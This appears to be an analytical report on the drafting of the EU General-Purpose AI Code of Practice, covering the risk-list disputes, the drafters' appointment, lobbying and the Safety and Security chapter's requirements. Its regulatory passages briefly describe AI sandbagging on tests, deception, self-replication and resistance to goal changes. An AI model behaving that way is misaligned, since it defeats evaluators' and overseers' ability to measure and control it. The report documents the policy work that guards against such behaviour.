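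The draft added a list of "additional risks for consideration" below the five compulsory risks, which included accidents, privacy, surveillance and the two kinds of abusive imagery. Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, report strong criticism that this split made large-scale discrimination optional. The draft does not support that criticism, because discrimination was still on the compulsory list. Companies also had to commit to considering the additional risks, a firmer duty than the "may" in the November draft.

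The second draft also explained how the drafters had chosen. Apart from the legal definition, they looked for harms that:

- happen quickly;
- set off further harms;
- are hard to reverse;
- need only a few people or events to cause them.

An engineered virus fits all four. Discrimination in recruitment fits them poorly, since it usually builds up through many separate decisions.

The case for including discrimination was stronger under the practical criteria. The drafters asked whether major international frameworks, including the G7 code, recognised a risk, whether a model's developer could assess it, and whether anyone had shown how. Researchers had been measuring bias in language models for years, whereas tests for loss of control were still new.

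The AI Office added a warning to the draft, saying that the list might belong in the Office's own guidelines instead, because systemic risk must mean the same thing for every provider, including those that do not sign the Code.

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a survey from the same month, asked 76 experts to rate 27 measures for reducing systemic risks. The experts had knowledge of AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, weapons, or discrimination and bias. They judged a broad range of the measures both effective and technically feasible.

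The researchers evidently regarded discrimination as a systemic risk, as the drafters did that month. But the researchers asked specialists which measures would work, not which risks a company should have to assess, so the survey cannot show that most specialists would have required companies to assess the risk of discrimination.

### The third draft and the letters of March 2025

The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published on 11 March, moved fundamental-rights risks from the compulsory list to an appendix of "other types of risks for potential consideration". The word "potential" made the commitment weaker than it had been in the second draft. The appendix also covered child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images.

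Two weeks later, the people who had negotiated the Act objected in a letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI model providers see EU legislators raise 'great concern'*). The signatories included Brando Benifei, Axel Voss and five other current or former MEPs from four political groups. Carme Artigas, who had represented the Spanish presidency in the trilogues, also signed.

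The signatories wrote that making the assessment of these risks voluntary was "never the intention of the trilogue agreement". In the full letter, which Fortune (2025) published, they accused the drafters of confusing how a model is classified with what its provider must assess. A model's capabilities help determine whether it belongs in the systemic-risk tier, but the signatories argued that once it does, its provider must assess all the systemic risks it poses, including those to fundamental rights and democracy. They compared this to the Digital Services Act, under which a platform large enough for the top category must assess a range of harms.

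The signatories also argued that a voluntary code could not narrow what legislators had agreed, because the EU's Court of Justice has held that only legislators can settle the essential elements of a law. They warned that a provider could, for example, adopt extreme political positions or make it easier to manipulate an election. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green MEP who signed the letter, wrote on social media that fundamental rights and democracy "are not voluntary", according to DutchNews' *MEPs warn Brussels on watering down AI risk regulations* (2025).

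Civil society groups, including the digital-rights group CDT Europe, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the children's charity 5Rights, sent their own letter, *Civil society's urgent warning* (CDT, 2025). They feared the change would also weaken other parts of the Code, because outside assessors would check only the risks a company had chosen to identify, and the company could refuse to tell its customers about the rest. Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris opposed the change for similar reasons in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (2025).

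The Future Society and Pour Demain, another organisation that works on AI policy, also signed the groups' letter. The Future Society had helped to popularise the idea of a separate tier for the most capable models, and now it wanted companies in that tier to look for discrimination too, so the dispute was not simply between people who feared extreme risks and people who cared about rights.

Some criticism came from the opposite direction. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, complained in *EU AI Act* (2025) that the draft would "enshrine two of the most problematic categories of systemic risk" while reducing transparency. It worried about the effect on smaller developers, a problem that leaving discrimination off the list would not have solved.

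### How the drafters defended the change

The drafters published an explainer with the third draft, and CDT and its co-signatories answered three of its arguments. The first was that the drafters wanted to make compliance "as easy as possible" by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used. These frameworks are company policies that set out which dangerous capabilities a developer will test for and what it will do if it finds them.

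The groups replied that only one of the frameworks cited in the explainer meaningfully addressed human rights and child sexual abuse material. Meta's and Google's frameworks omitted bias and discrimination. This is a good objection to using company policies to decide which risks matter, since the companies wrote them for their own purposes, but it is less persuasive against using them as a model for how to test.

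The drafters' second argument was that harms to fundamental rights arise more clearly in finished products than in models. A recruitment company knows which applicants its software rejects, but the model's developer usually does not. The groups answered that training and fine-tuning cause some of the bias, and that the Act gives model developers duties regardless of their customers' duties. They also cited a taxonomy of hazards by the engineering consortium MLCommons as proof that identifying such hazards in general-purpose models is practical.

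Yoshua Bengio, who chaired one of the Code's working groups, had signed a letter in November 2023 arguing that only developers can deal with a model's inherent risks. The groups now used much the same reasoning against the Code. The drafters could still answer that the Act has separate rules for recruitment software and other high-risk uses, but no equivalent for a model that evades control. That answer has weakened since the Digital Omnibus postponed the main high-risk rules.

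The third argument was a legal one about the word "specific" in the definition of systemic risk. The chairs and vice-chairs responsible for this part of the Code repeated this argument in a statement accompanying the final text, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They wrote that the "core component" of the definition is that a risk must be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. They also asked the Commission to state clearly in its enforcement priorities that the duties apply only to such risks.

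The drafters' argument follows the wording of Article 3 more closely. In their letter, the negotiators described the definition but did not explain what "specific to the high-impact capabilities" would add if every serious risk from a model in the tier counted as systemic. The signatories had accepted that phrase in December 2023, and their letter, written 15 months later, is not a neutral record of what they meant by it.

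But the recital gives bias and disinformation as examples of systemic risks, which makes it hard to argue that legislators wanted to leave them out. The European Commission had also used both as examples in December 2024. A court could reasonably conclude that discrimination counts when advanced capabilities make it substantially worse. That reading would be narrower than the negotiators wanted, but a company still could not ignore discrimination.

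### Identifying risks beyond the final four

The final Code of July 2025 comes close to this middle position. It specifies four risks that every signatory must assess:

- *Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:* a model makes attacks or accidents much easier or more harmful.
- *Loss of control:* people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- *Cyber offence:* a model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale, for example on critical infrastructure.
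- *Harmful manipulation:* a model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

The entry on loss of control is much more detailed than the phrase from Bletchley. It mentions deception, self-replication, resistance to having goals changed, power-seeking and the autonomous creation of other AI systems, all established subjects of research on loss of control. The entry on harmful manipulation mentions damage to democratic processes and fundamental rights, including exploitation based on protected characteristics such as ethnicity or sex.

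A company must also look for other systemic risks in three steps, the first of which is to list possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must draw on the Code's examples, whose subjects include non-discrimination, privacy, mental health, the environment, concentration of power and both kinds of abusive imagery. It must also take into account serious incidents, near misses and relevant information from the AI Office or the scientific panel.

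The company then analyses the nature and possible sources of each risk. To count as systemic, a risk must meet every part of the Article 3 definition. The company also considers contributing characteristics, such as speed and whether the harm is reversible. In the third step, it decides which risks on its list are systemic.

Suppose a company finds that its new model ranks women's job applications slightly lower than men's. It has to put discrimination on its initial list of risks. It would probably accept that the bias could spread, because many recruitment firms might build on the model. But it could remove discrimination from the list by arguing that older and weaker models have the same bias, so the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities. This would be harder to argue if the model could run an entire recruitment process without supervision and earlier models could not. For the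 four specified risks, the company cannot avoid an assessment by arguing that the harm would not spread or that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities.

Under the final Code, companies must cover four systemic risks but can dismiss any other after analysing it. Torchio and Goodger, of the Brussels think tank the European Policy Centre, are therefore too generous when they praise the Code for no longer distinguishing between systemic risks. They also recommend adding discrimination to the Code's list in a future revision, which would be unnecessary if the Code treated all risks alike. They thank experts from Pour Demain and the Future of Life Institute for contributing to their paper.

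### Did AI safety displace the safety of people?

The groups' letter alleged more than a drafting error. The groups, joined by academics including Karine Caunes, editor-in-chief of the *European Law Journal*, warned that the Code could turn the protection of fundamental rights and children into "discretionary business decisions", while companies still had to assess loss of control. Critics who make this charge believe that concern with how AI models behave has displaced the protection of the people those models affect.

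The charge fits the third draft fairly well. Of the six risks in the first draft, discrimination is the only one that the drafters later removed from the compulsory list without making it part of another. But the contrast between safe models and safe people is misleading for the risks that remained, because biological attacks, attacks on hospitals' computer systems and election manipulation all harm people. The disagreement was about whether companies should have to assess common, existing harms as well as rarer ones that could be much worse.

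*Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* mentions research on how disinformation and hate speech may weaken a society's ability to deal with more extreme dangers. If they do, someone who worries mainly about catastrophe also has a reason to reduce these harms. This is a hypothesis, but it might help explain why organisations with different priorities signed the same letter.

The final Code addresses part of this criticism. Companies must now at least consider non-discrimination and abusive imagery, and must examine "capabilities that could cause the persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights" as a possible source of risk. The rights groups and MEPs can reasonably claim some credit, because they complained about these omissions in March and the drafters addressed them in the next version. But they did not get discrimination back on the compulsory list. Benifei and his fellow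 MEP Michael McNamara still welcomed the Code as a "compromise", according to Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice*.

Frontier-risk experts' interest in extreme risks does not fully explain why the drafters dropped discrimination from the compulsory risks between December and March, because the same team had twice made it compulsory. The explainer suggests that they wanted to make the Code easier for companies to adopt, and the companies' own frameworks already concentrated on dangerous capabilities. Benifei told Fortune that the political climate might also have played a part.

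## The appointment and work of the Code of Practice drafters

Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code of Practice, and nine of them were responsible for the Safety and Security chapter, which applies only to the systemic-risk tier. At least five of the nine had worked mainly on severe dangers from advanced AI. Frontier-risk experts had mostly tried to influence the rules from outside until then, but some were now writing the text.

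Legislators left the drafters a lot to decide, because Article 55 does not specify how providers must test their models or reduce risks. Zenner and Kutterer (2024), in *Pivotal moment for EU AI regulation*, describe codes as a "third way" between the Parliament and the governments that opposed binding rules. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) attributes the vague provisions to general-purpose AI's late entry into the legislative process. That explanation fits the systemic-risk tier better than general-purpose AI as a whole. The provisions were also vague because there were no agreed tests for dangerous abilities, and an article that named particular tests would soon have been out of date.

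According to Zenner and Kutterer, the idea of a code came mainly from Commissioner Thierry Breton, who used the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation as a model. Many who assessed the first version of the disinformation code, from 2018, thought that companies had promised too little, too late. The Commission then pushed the companies to do better, brought in civil society and pressed the participants to appoint an independent academic as chair. The AI Office drew on this experience when it planned the new code.

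### From a provider-led plan to an open call

Article 56 would have allowed the companies to lead the process, since it makes involving civil society, academics and other experts optional. In early July 2024, *EU AI Office delegates codes of practice for AI models* (Bertuzzi, 2024) reported that outside consultants would manage the drafting.

A group of MEPs including Brando Benifei then wrote to the AI Office. ANSA's *AI office must open to society, academia, businesses* (2024) reports that they worried the Commission intended to involve only providers at first, which might let companies "define concrete practices on their own terms". Breton replied that there would be an open call, according to Bertuzzi's *EU's AI Office to make open call for help* (2024). The AI Office published the call on 30 July.

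The MEPs probably deserve much of the credit for opening up the process, since Breton announced the call in response to their letter. They had asked for a wider range of participants, not specifically for more frontier-risk experts.

The other route to detailed rules, a harmonised standard, would have given companies a larger role. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that the responsible European standards committee is made up largely of people from industry. Academics and civil society may join, but few do, often because they lack the resources or do not know that they can.

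### How the AI Office chose the drafters

The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) set three criteria for the unpaid roles of chair and vice-chair. Applicants needed expertise in the subject of at least one working group. They had to be able to summarise highly technical comments, moderate large discussions and be available every week until April 2025. They also had to be independent, with "no financial interest or other interest" that could affect their objectivity.

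The rules for taking part were looser for researchers than for campaigners. A civil society organisation needed a presence in the EU and had to represent a group that the Code would affect. Academics and independent experts could live anywhere, so people at Oxford, Stanford or Montréal were eligible.

In late September, three MEPs, including Zenner's employer Axel Voss, asked the Commission how it was choosing the chairs and whether they could deliver an adequate Code in so little time. Bertuzzi (2024), in *EU lawmakers question commission's selection of chairs*, reported that a change in the Commission's leadership might have disrupted the appointments. The MEPs had received no answer when the Commission announced the thirteen names on 30 September, according to Kroet (2024), in *European Commission appoints 13 experts to draft AI Code*.

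The experts led four working groups:

- Group 1 covered transparency and copyright, for all general-purpose models.
- Group 2 covered the identification and assessment of systemic risks.
- Group 3 covered technical measures to reduce those risks, including cybersecurity.
- Group 4 covered risk management inside companies, including incident reports.

The European Commission published short biographies of the experts in *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. These are the nine who led the three safety groups:

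| Drafter | Role | Post at the time | Earlier work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matthias Samwald | Chair, group 2 | Associate professor, Medical University of Vienna | AI for science and medicine, including its safety and reliability |
| Marta Ziosi | Vice-chair, group 2 | Postdoctoral researcher, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Algorithmic bias, then standards for frontier AI |
| Alexander Zacherl | Vice-chair, group 2 | Independent systems designer | Helped build the UK AI Safety Institute's team for evaluating autonomous systems; previously at DeepMind |
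| Yoshua Bengio | Chair, group 3 | Professor, Université de Montréal; scientific director of the research institute Mila | Deep learning; public appeals about AI risk |
| Daniel Privitera | Vice-chair, group 3 | Executive director, KIRA Center, a Berlin policy non-profit | Lead writer of the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI |
| Nitarshan Rajkumar | Vice-chair, group 3 | PhD candidate, University of Cambridge | Co-founded the UK AI Safety Institute while advising a British minister; previously at Mila |
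| Marietje Schaake | Chair, group 4 | Fellow, Stanford University | MEP from 2009 to 2019, working on trade, foreign and technology policy |
| Markus Anderljung | Vice-chair, group 4 | Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) | AI regulation and compute governance |
| Anka Reuel | Vice-chair, group 4 | PhD candidate, Stanford University | Technical AI governance |

Bengio, Privitera, Rajkumar, Zacherl and Anderljung clearly came from the frontier-risk field. Ziosi had moved into it from research on bias, and Reuel worked in a related area. Schaake had a background in politics and Samwald in medical AI, although *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, credits him with good work on evaluating models. People from outside the field therefore chaired two of the three safety groups, but most of the groups' vice-chairs came from within it.

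Several of the nine had already taken public positions on regulating these models. Bengio and Schaake had signed the letters of November 2023 calling for binding duties on foundation models. Anderljung had co-written the paper that suggested a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Rishi Bommasani, who had argued against relying on compute, also became a vice-chair, but in the group on transparency and copyright.

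The Commission said it had also considered geographical diversity and gender balance, but it did not explain individual choices. The small number of qualified candidates may explain much of the result. The safety groups had to decide how to test models for dangerous abilities and protect them from theft, subjects on which frontier-risk researchers had done much of the research. Zenner and Kutterer had warned before the appointments that AI safety was a young field and that many of its leading experts lived outside the EU. They nevertheless recommended appointing a significant number of internationally known experts, partly because foreign companies would then find it easier to accept the Code. Kutterer was an adviser to SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk.

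### Three drafts in ten months

The drafters started from the responses to a public consultation that the AI Office had opened alongside its call for participants. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening plenary, held online on 30 September. The chairs met the model providers separately on 23 October and published a first draft three weeks later.

| Stage | Date | Participation |
|---|---|---|
| Public consultation | From 30 July 2024 | Almost 430 submissions |
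| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 354 written comments; deadline 28 November |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | Comments until 15 January |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | Comments until 30 March |
| Final Code | 10 July 2025 | In total, more than 1,400 participants and 1,600 responses to the three drafts |

Each draft went through a similar cycle in which the working groups discussed it online, participants sent written comments, and the chairs reported back to a plenary. The chairs also held workshops for providers and met officials from the national governments. After the first draft, for example, they presented their work to the AI Board, which represents the governments, on 10 December and to MEPs the next day, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024).

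The schedule was tight. Participants had two weeks to comment on the first draft. The chairs, who were volunteers with other jobs, then had three weeks to read the 354 responses, about 17 a day, and publish a new version. In their introduction to the second draft, they acknowledged that they had mainly refined individual commitments and had not made sure that all the parts fitted together or were easy to understand.

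The third draft was due in the week of 17 February but came out about three weeks late. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* attributes the delay to the chairs and cites a revised Commission timetable. Some participants told campaigners that the AI Office had not informed them and that the draft simply appeared in their inboxes.

The final version missed its deadline of 2 May. The Commission attributed the delay to requests to extend the consultations, according to Euronews (2025). By then, there was also political pressure to delay the rules themselves. The Code came out 23 days before the duties began to apply. The AI Office counted 18 working group meetings and plenaries in its closing message, which CEPIC's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reproduces.

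### Who held the pen

Zenner and Kutterer called the chairs and vice-chairs the "de facto pen holders". Their formal task was to synthesise participants' submissions, but a chair who receives hundreds of conflicting comments has to choose between them. The AI Office asked participants to look for common ground and gave them no vote. The final text was to reflect their submissions "as far as possible" while putting the Act into practice convincingly.

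The AI Office had considerable influence of its own. It appointed the chairs, worked with them to keep the text consistent, and oversaw the process. The list of systemic risks, probably the most disputed part of the safety chapter, was to start from a proposal by the AI Office. The Office also wrote separate guidelines on which models and companies the rules covered.

The chairs had no power to put the Code into effect. The AI Office and the AI Board had to assess whether it was adequate, and if it was not, the Commission could write common rules itself. The Office and the Board approved the Code in the week before 2 August 2025, according to Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*. Companies could not change the text without the chairs' agreement, but they could refuse to sign it. A code that no major developer signed would have had little value, so the drafters had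 a strong reason to take the companies' objections seriously.

The nine safety drafters described some of these limits in a joint statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, dated the day of publication. They said that writing the chapter had involved "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints", but they considered it the best framework of its kind in the world. They had written it on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it, and had repeatedly told the AI Office so. However, they expected the compute threshold to cover hundreds of models within a few years. They could not change the threshold, so they asked the Commission to raise it or find another way to limit the tier.

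They also wanted a review about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases, and a safe way for employees of AI companies to report problems. They praised the AI Office's staff but thought it had far too few, and recommended expanding its safety unit to 100 people. They said the staff were so busy with urgent deadlines that it was "nobody's job" to follow developments at the frontier. If this is accurate, the AI Office relied heavily on the outside experts for technical judgement, and would have found it harder to overrule them on technical questions than the formal rules suggest. The drafters had an interest in presenting their expertise as scarce, but they were also well placed to see how the Office worked.

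### The workshops for model providers

The most persistent complaint was that the companies the Code would regulate had better access to its drafters than anyone else. The AI Office had announced from the start that it would hold separate workshops for providers, on the grounds that they were the Code's "main addressees". It promised to share minutes with all participants.

*Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, reports that the AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations as participants. Fifteen US companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, made up almost half of those reportedly invited to the provider workshops. About 350 other organisations could not attend and, according to the investigation's sources, never received the minutes.

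Participants had few chances to argue a point in their own meetings. They submitted questions in advance through an online tool and voted for the ones they liked. The AI Office normally took the ten most popular questions, although sources said it sometimes avoided controversial ones. Participants could not unmute themselves or write comments during a meeting, but could react with emojis. Applications to speak about a draft sometimes closed before the draft was available.

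Participants also found it hard to organise. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of the individuals taking part and did not get one, so she wrote down the names she saw on the screen and looked them up afterwards. Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *European Parliament to remain 'alert' in AI Act's early days* that MEPs had asked for the list of participants in October.

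Google made the opposite complaint in a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, objecting that other participants "heavily outweighed" model developers. This was true of the number of organisations, but the developers had their own meetings with the chairs and could assign more staff to the work. Many civil society organisations relied on one or two people to follow the whole process. According to *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025), the Commission denied that technology companies had more access. This denial is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own schedule, which listed a fourth round of provider workshops in March 2025. Civil society got its first dedicated workshop only after the third draft.

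Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain was more sympathetic, telling the investigators that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise because the Act did not oblige the AI Office to include civil society at all. The process was fairly open compared with the provider-only start that MEPs had feared in July 2024.

Nemitz and Oueslati argued in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025) that access became more unequal towards the end, when the Commission gave privileged access to a few leading US companies. Companies also bypassed the drafters by meeting an official from Commissioner Henna Virkkunen's office, whom they asked for a code that was "as simple as possible".

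### Whether the comments changed anything

Civil society groups complained that their contributions had little effect. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a group that defends freedom of expression, said the organisers told them at the workshop after the third draft that "there would only be minor changes possible". Reporters Without Borders left the process. Others stayed because they feared the Code would be even weaker without them, although one representative worried that taking part would help the AI Office "rubber stamp" the result.

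The evidence of influence is clearer for the companies. According to lobbying papers seen by Corporate Europe Observatory, Microsoft and Google both asked, in identical wording, for large-scale illegal discrimination to become an optional risk. The third draft made that change. The request was specific and came first, which is good but not conclusive evidence of influence. The drafters gave legal and practical reasons of their own and might have made the change anyway.

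The groups' protests of March 2025 also had some effect on the final Code. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that took part in all four working groups, found most of its recommendations in the final text. It welcomed the wider range of risks and the requirement for outside evaluations of some models. Its experience suggests that detailed technical proposals could succeed without access to the provider workshops. However, Partnership on AI had published work on documenting and testing models for years, so it was much better prepared than a writers' association.

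Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports a related complaint from people who otherwise praised the process as inclusive. They thought the speed of drafting and the technical knowledge required had kept others from taking part. This may have helped frontier-risk organisations, which could discuss model evaluations with the chairs in technical terms.

The chairs tried to make their work easier to follow. In their introduction to the first draft, Oliver, Peukert and colleagues promised to share their thinking as early as possible and asked for "constructive criticism". Zacherl built an unofficial website, *Code of Practice* (2025), with the full text and the chairs' answers to common questions. This made the drafts more accessible, but participants still could not see from it why the chairs had accepted one comment and rejected another.

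### The outside consultants

The AI Office hired the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Brussels think tank CEPS to support the drafting. CEPS had criticised the addition of new rules for foundation models during the trilogues. Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that the contractors handled communications, collected questions for meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments. The last task gave them some influence over what the drafters noticed, because the drafters had little time to read every response closely.

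All three had ties to model providers. Microsoft chose Wavestone in 2023 to help French companies adopt its Copilot assistant, and gave it a partner award at the end of 2024, when the consultancy was already working on the Code. Accenture, which sells services based on several providers' models, bought Intellera in April 2024. CEPS's corporate members, who pay €15,000 to €30,000 a year, included Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

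In June 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained to the European Ombudsman that the Commission should have rejected contractors with a commercial interest in the rules. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the two groups consulted, said that such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest and were "not illegal", but might be a problem from a democratic point of view. He wanted to know whether the contractors had declared their ties and whether the Commission had checked them. Wavestone would not discuss its tasks, and the other two contractors did not reply to the groups. Nobody has publicly identified a passage of the Code that the contractors changed.

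### Did the drafters go beyond the Act?

Companies argued that the drafters were writing new law. In a confidential paper, Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". Microsoft and Google told national governments that its requirements "go beyond the scope of the AI Act".

This objection is hard to settle in general because the Act is brief. Any useful explanation of how to "assess and mitigate" a risk will contain steps that are not in Article 55. The drafters could reasonably add detail to an existing duty but not create a separate one, and the difference is often a matter of opinion. A company that disagreed with the drafters could decline to sign the Code.

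Others thought the drafters had done less than the Act required. The Act's negotiators made this complaint about fundamental rights in March 2025. In February 2026, the European Ombudswoman opened an inquiry after an MEP raised a similar concern about energy, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies* (2026). The Act requires providers to keep information on the energy used to develop their models, but the Code allegedly allows exceptions.

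The companies resisted the copyright rules more strongly than the safety rules. A non-profit representative who followed the talks told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry had pushed back against outside evaluations and risk reduction, but that this was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". BusinessEurope called copyright the "make or break" chapter. The dispute over copyright may therefore have given the safety drafters more freedom.

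### The drafters' own ties

The AI Office described the chairs as independent experts. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, instead describes the working groups as "led by members of civil society" and warns of overly prescriptive and "possibly dangerous" rules. That description of the leadership fits Privitera, who ran a policy non-profit, and arguably Anderljung, but not most of the others, who worked at universities. Some of them had also campaigned in public for stricter rules, however.

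Open Philanthropy, an effective altruist funder of the frontier-risk field, had supported GovAI, where Anderljung worked. The Commission's biography of him mentions GovAI only in a list of his earlier roles. A model provider has a financial stake in how strict a code is, but a grant to a research centre does not give its staff one. The drafters also had links to industry, as Zacherl had worked at Google's DeepMind.

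According to their official biographies, none of the nine worked for a model provider when the AI Office appointed them. Their existing opinions were a harder problem. Someone who has spent years warning about loss of control will probably consider it a serious risk, just as a former company engineer may consider some tests impractical. The AI Office could hardly have found experts without opinions on these subjects. It could have let outsiders judge the balance by publishing the appointees' declarations of interests. Applicants had to declare their direct and indirect interests, but the call said only that the declarations of those appointed "might" become public.

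## What the Safety and Security chapter requires and how the drafts changed

The nine safety drafters turned the four duties of Article 55 into ten commitments, set out in a 40-page chapter of the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Their second draft had 19 commitments for providers in the systemic-risk tier, and their third had 16. The number fell mostly because the drafters merged commitments, but they also weakened or dropped several duties that frontier-risk experts cared about. For some of these changes, the drafters cited objections from providers.

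The basic procedure hardly changed between drafts. A company sets its own limits in advance on how much risk it will accept, measures the risk its model poses, and releases the model only if the risk is within those limits. It has to justify the limits to the AI Office.

### One model's path through the procedure

Suppose a company is training Kestrel, an imaginary model that will turn out to be very good at breaking into computer networks. On 1 March, the company notifies the Commission that the training will exceed the compute threshold. It plans to release Kestrel on 1 June.

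The company first needs a Safety and Security Framework, a document that explains how it assesses and reduces systemic risks across its models. It must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before the release, so the deadline here is 29 March. It must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it. In the framework, the company sets out when it will run quick tests during development, for example each time training compute passes a certain level, and when it expects to build a model more dangerous than any it already has.

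The company next identifies risks, including cyber offence, one of the four that every signatory must assess. It writes scenarios of how the harm might happen, such as a criminal gang using Kestrel to find an unknown flaw in hospital software and lock the patient records. These scenarios affect the later tests because the testers must be at least as good at getting dangerous help from the model as the attackers in the scenario.

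The company then analyses each risk. It collects background information, such as records of past incidents and the abilities of competing models, and works out the steps by which Kestrel could lead to harm. It must estimate the probability and severity of that harm, but the estimates can be as rough as "moderate" or "critical".

The chapter's requirements for tests are much stricter. Tests must be at least "state of the art", and testers need access to the version of Kestrel with the fewest safeguards, because a model's refusals may hide abilities that an attacker could still reach. Testers should give the model suitable tools and computing power, and sometimes train it further. They also have to guard against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly because it has detected a test. Under the chapter, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests. For a June release,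 testing would have to start by early May, or sooner if the company wants time to fix what it finds.

Independent outsiders must also test Kestrel. If the company searches early and finds nobody qualified, it can continue without them, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

That decision depends on risk tiers, which the company has already defined in its framework. The tiers must be measurable and based on what a model can do, and at least one must be above the model's current level. For cyber offence, the company might have chosen these:

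- *Tier 1:* the model helps an experienced attacker work faster.
- *Tier 2:* it breaks into a poorly defended company network without help.
- *Tier 3:* it breaks into a well-defended network without help.

Kestrel reaches Tier 2 in the tests and comes close to Tier 3. The company has to add a safety margin because the tests may have missed something, the model may improve after release, and safeguards may fail. It therefore treats Kestrel as a Tier 3 model, which its framework bars it from releasing without strong safeguards.

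The company could train Kestrel to refuse requests for attacks, filter what users type and what the model answers, or give only vetted security researchers access to its full abilities. The safeguards must withstand deliberate attempts to get around them. The company then repeats the assessment but can reuse the parts that are still valid. If the risk is still unacceptable, the company cannot release the model. If the risk becomes unacceptable after release, the company must restrict or withdraw the model as necessary.

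These safeguards are of little use if someone steals the model's parameters, or weights, because the thief can train the model to stop refusing requests. The company therefore keeps a register of every copy, encrypts the copies, checks the backgrounds of employees who can access them and isolates the model so that it cannot copy itself elsewhere. The company can replace any measure on the chapter's list with another that achieves the same aim. A model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than one that anyone can already download.

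The company also divides responsibility for systemic risk among four groups of people. In the arrangement the chapter presumes sufficient, a board committee oversees the work and executives such as the head of research manage the risks. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors those executives but cannot also run research or product development. An internal auditor or similar person tells the board whether the system works. Small companies can give some of these roles to individual board members.

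By 1 June, the AI Office must receive a Model Report, which includes:

- the company's reasons for considering the risks acceptable, and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold;
- all relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test;
- any available reports from the outside evaluators;
- the principles the model should follow and its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a user types anything;
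- the company's plans for developing the model over the next six months.

The random samples make it harder for a company to show officials only its best results. The AI Office can accept a shorter interim report if it believes the company is acting in good faith, and wait up to 15 business days for the rest, in this case until about 22 June. The company must normally update the report within six months if Kestrel is still one of its most capable models on the market. It must also complete an update before releasing a change to Kestrel that seriously undermines the reasons it originally gave.

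In September, attackers use Kestrel to break into an electricity company. The deadline for the first report depends on the harm:

| Result of the incident | First report after the company learns that its model was involved |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
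| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The company must report an incident even if it only has good reason to suspect that Kestrel caused the harm. It must then send an update at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Hackers rarely disclose which model they used, so a company would learn of few incidents without looking for them. The chapter therefore requires it to search sources such as police reports, news and social media, and to tell users and other companies how to report incidents.

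### Four versions of the same duties

The drafters changed seven duties that matter particularly to people worried about severe harms:

| | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside tests before release | "Sufficient" independent testing | Only if the model may add new risk or the company lacks expertise | Required unless the model is "sufficiently safe" | Required unless the model is as safe as an earlier one or no evaluator is available |
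| Risk limits | Tiers, one of them intolerable without safeguards | Tiers comparable between companies where possible | Duty to keep risks at acceptable levels | Measurable tiers that each company chooses |
| Duties before release | Tests during training; report sent before release | Assessment before internal use too; report due at release | Assessment starts during development | Lighter tests during development; full assessment before release |
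| Theft of weights | Protection proportionate to risk | A named security standard | The same standard or an equivalent, and higher goals | The company's own goal, above a minimum |
| Whistleblowers | Reporting channels and protection | Detailed list of existing legal duties | Promise not to retaliate | Examples of a healthy risk culture |
| Serious incidents | Report "without undue delay" | Same, with more detail on contents | Same, under specified conditions | First report within 2 to 15 days |
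| Publication | Framework and reports, with redactions | Same, but shorter documents can replace the reports | Where necessary to assess and reduce risks | Summaries, where necessary |

The second draft also contained numerical targets, such as repeating all the tests relevant to the highest risk tier every six months, and half of those for lower tiers. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) removed every such target and told readers not to expect them in the final version. The drafters said they had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead. Numerical targets would have made compliance easy to check, but a company could have met them by running many poor tests.

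### Outside evaluation

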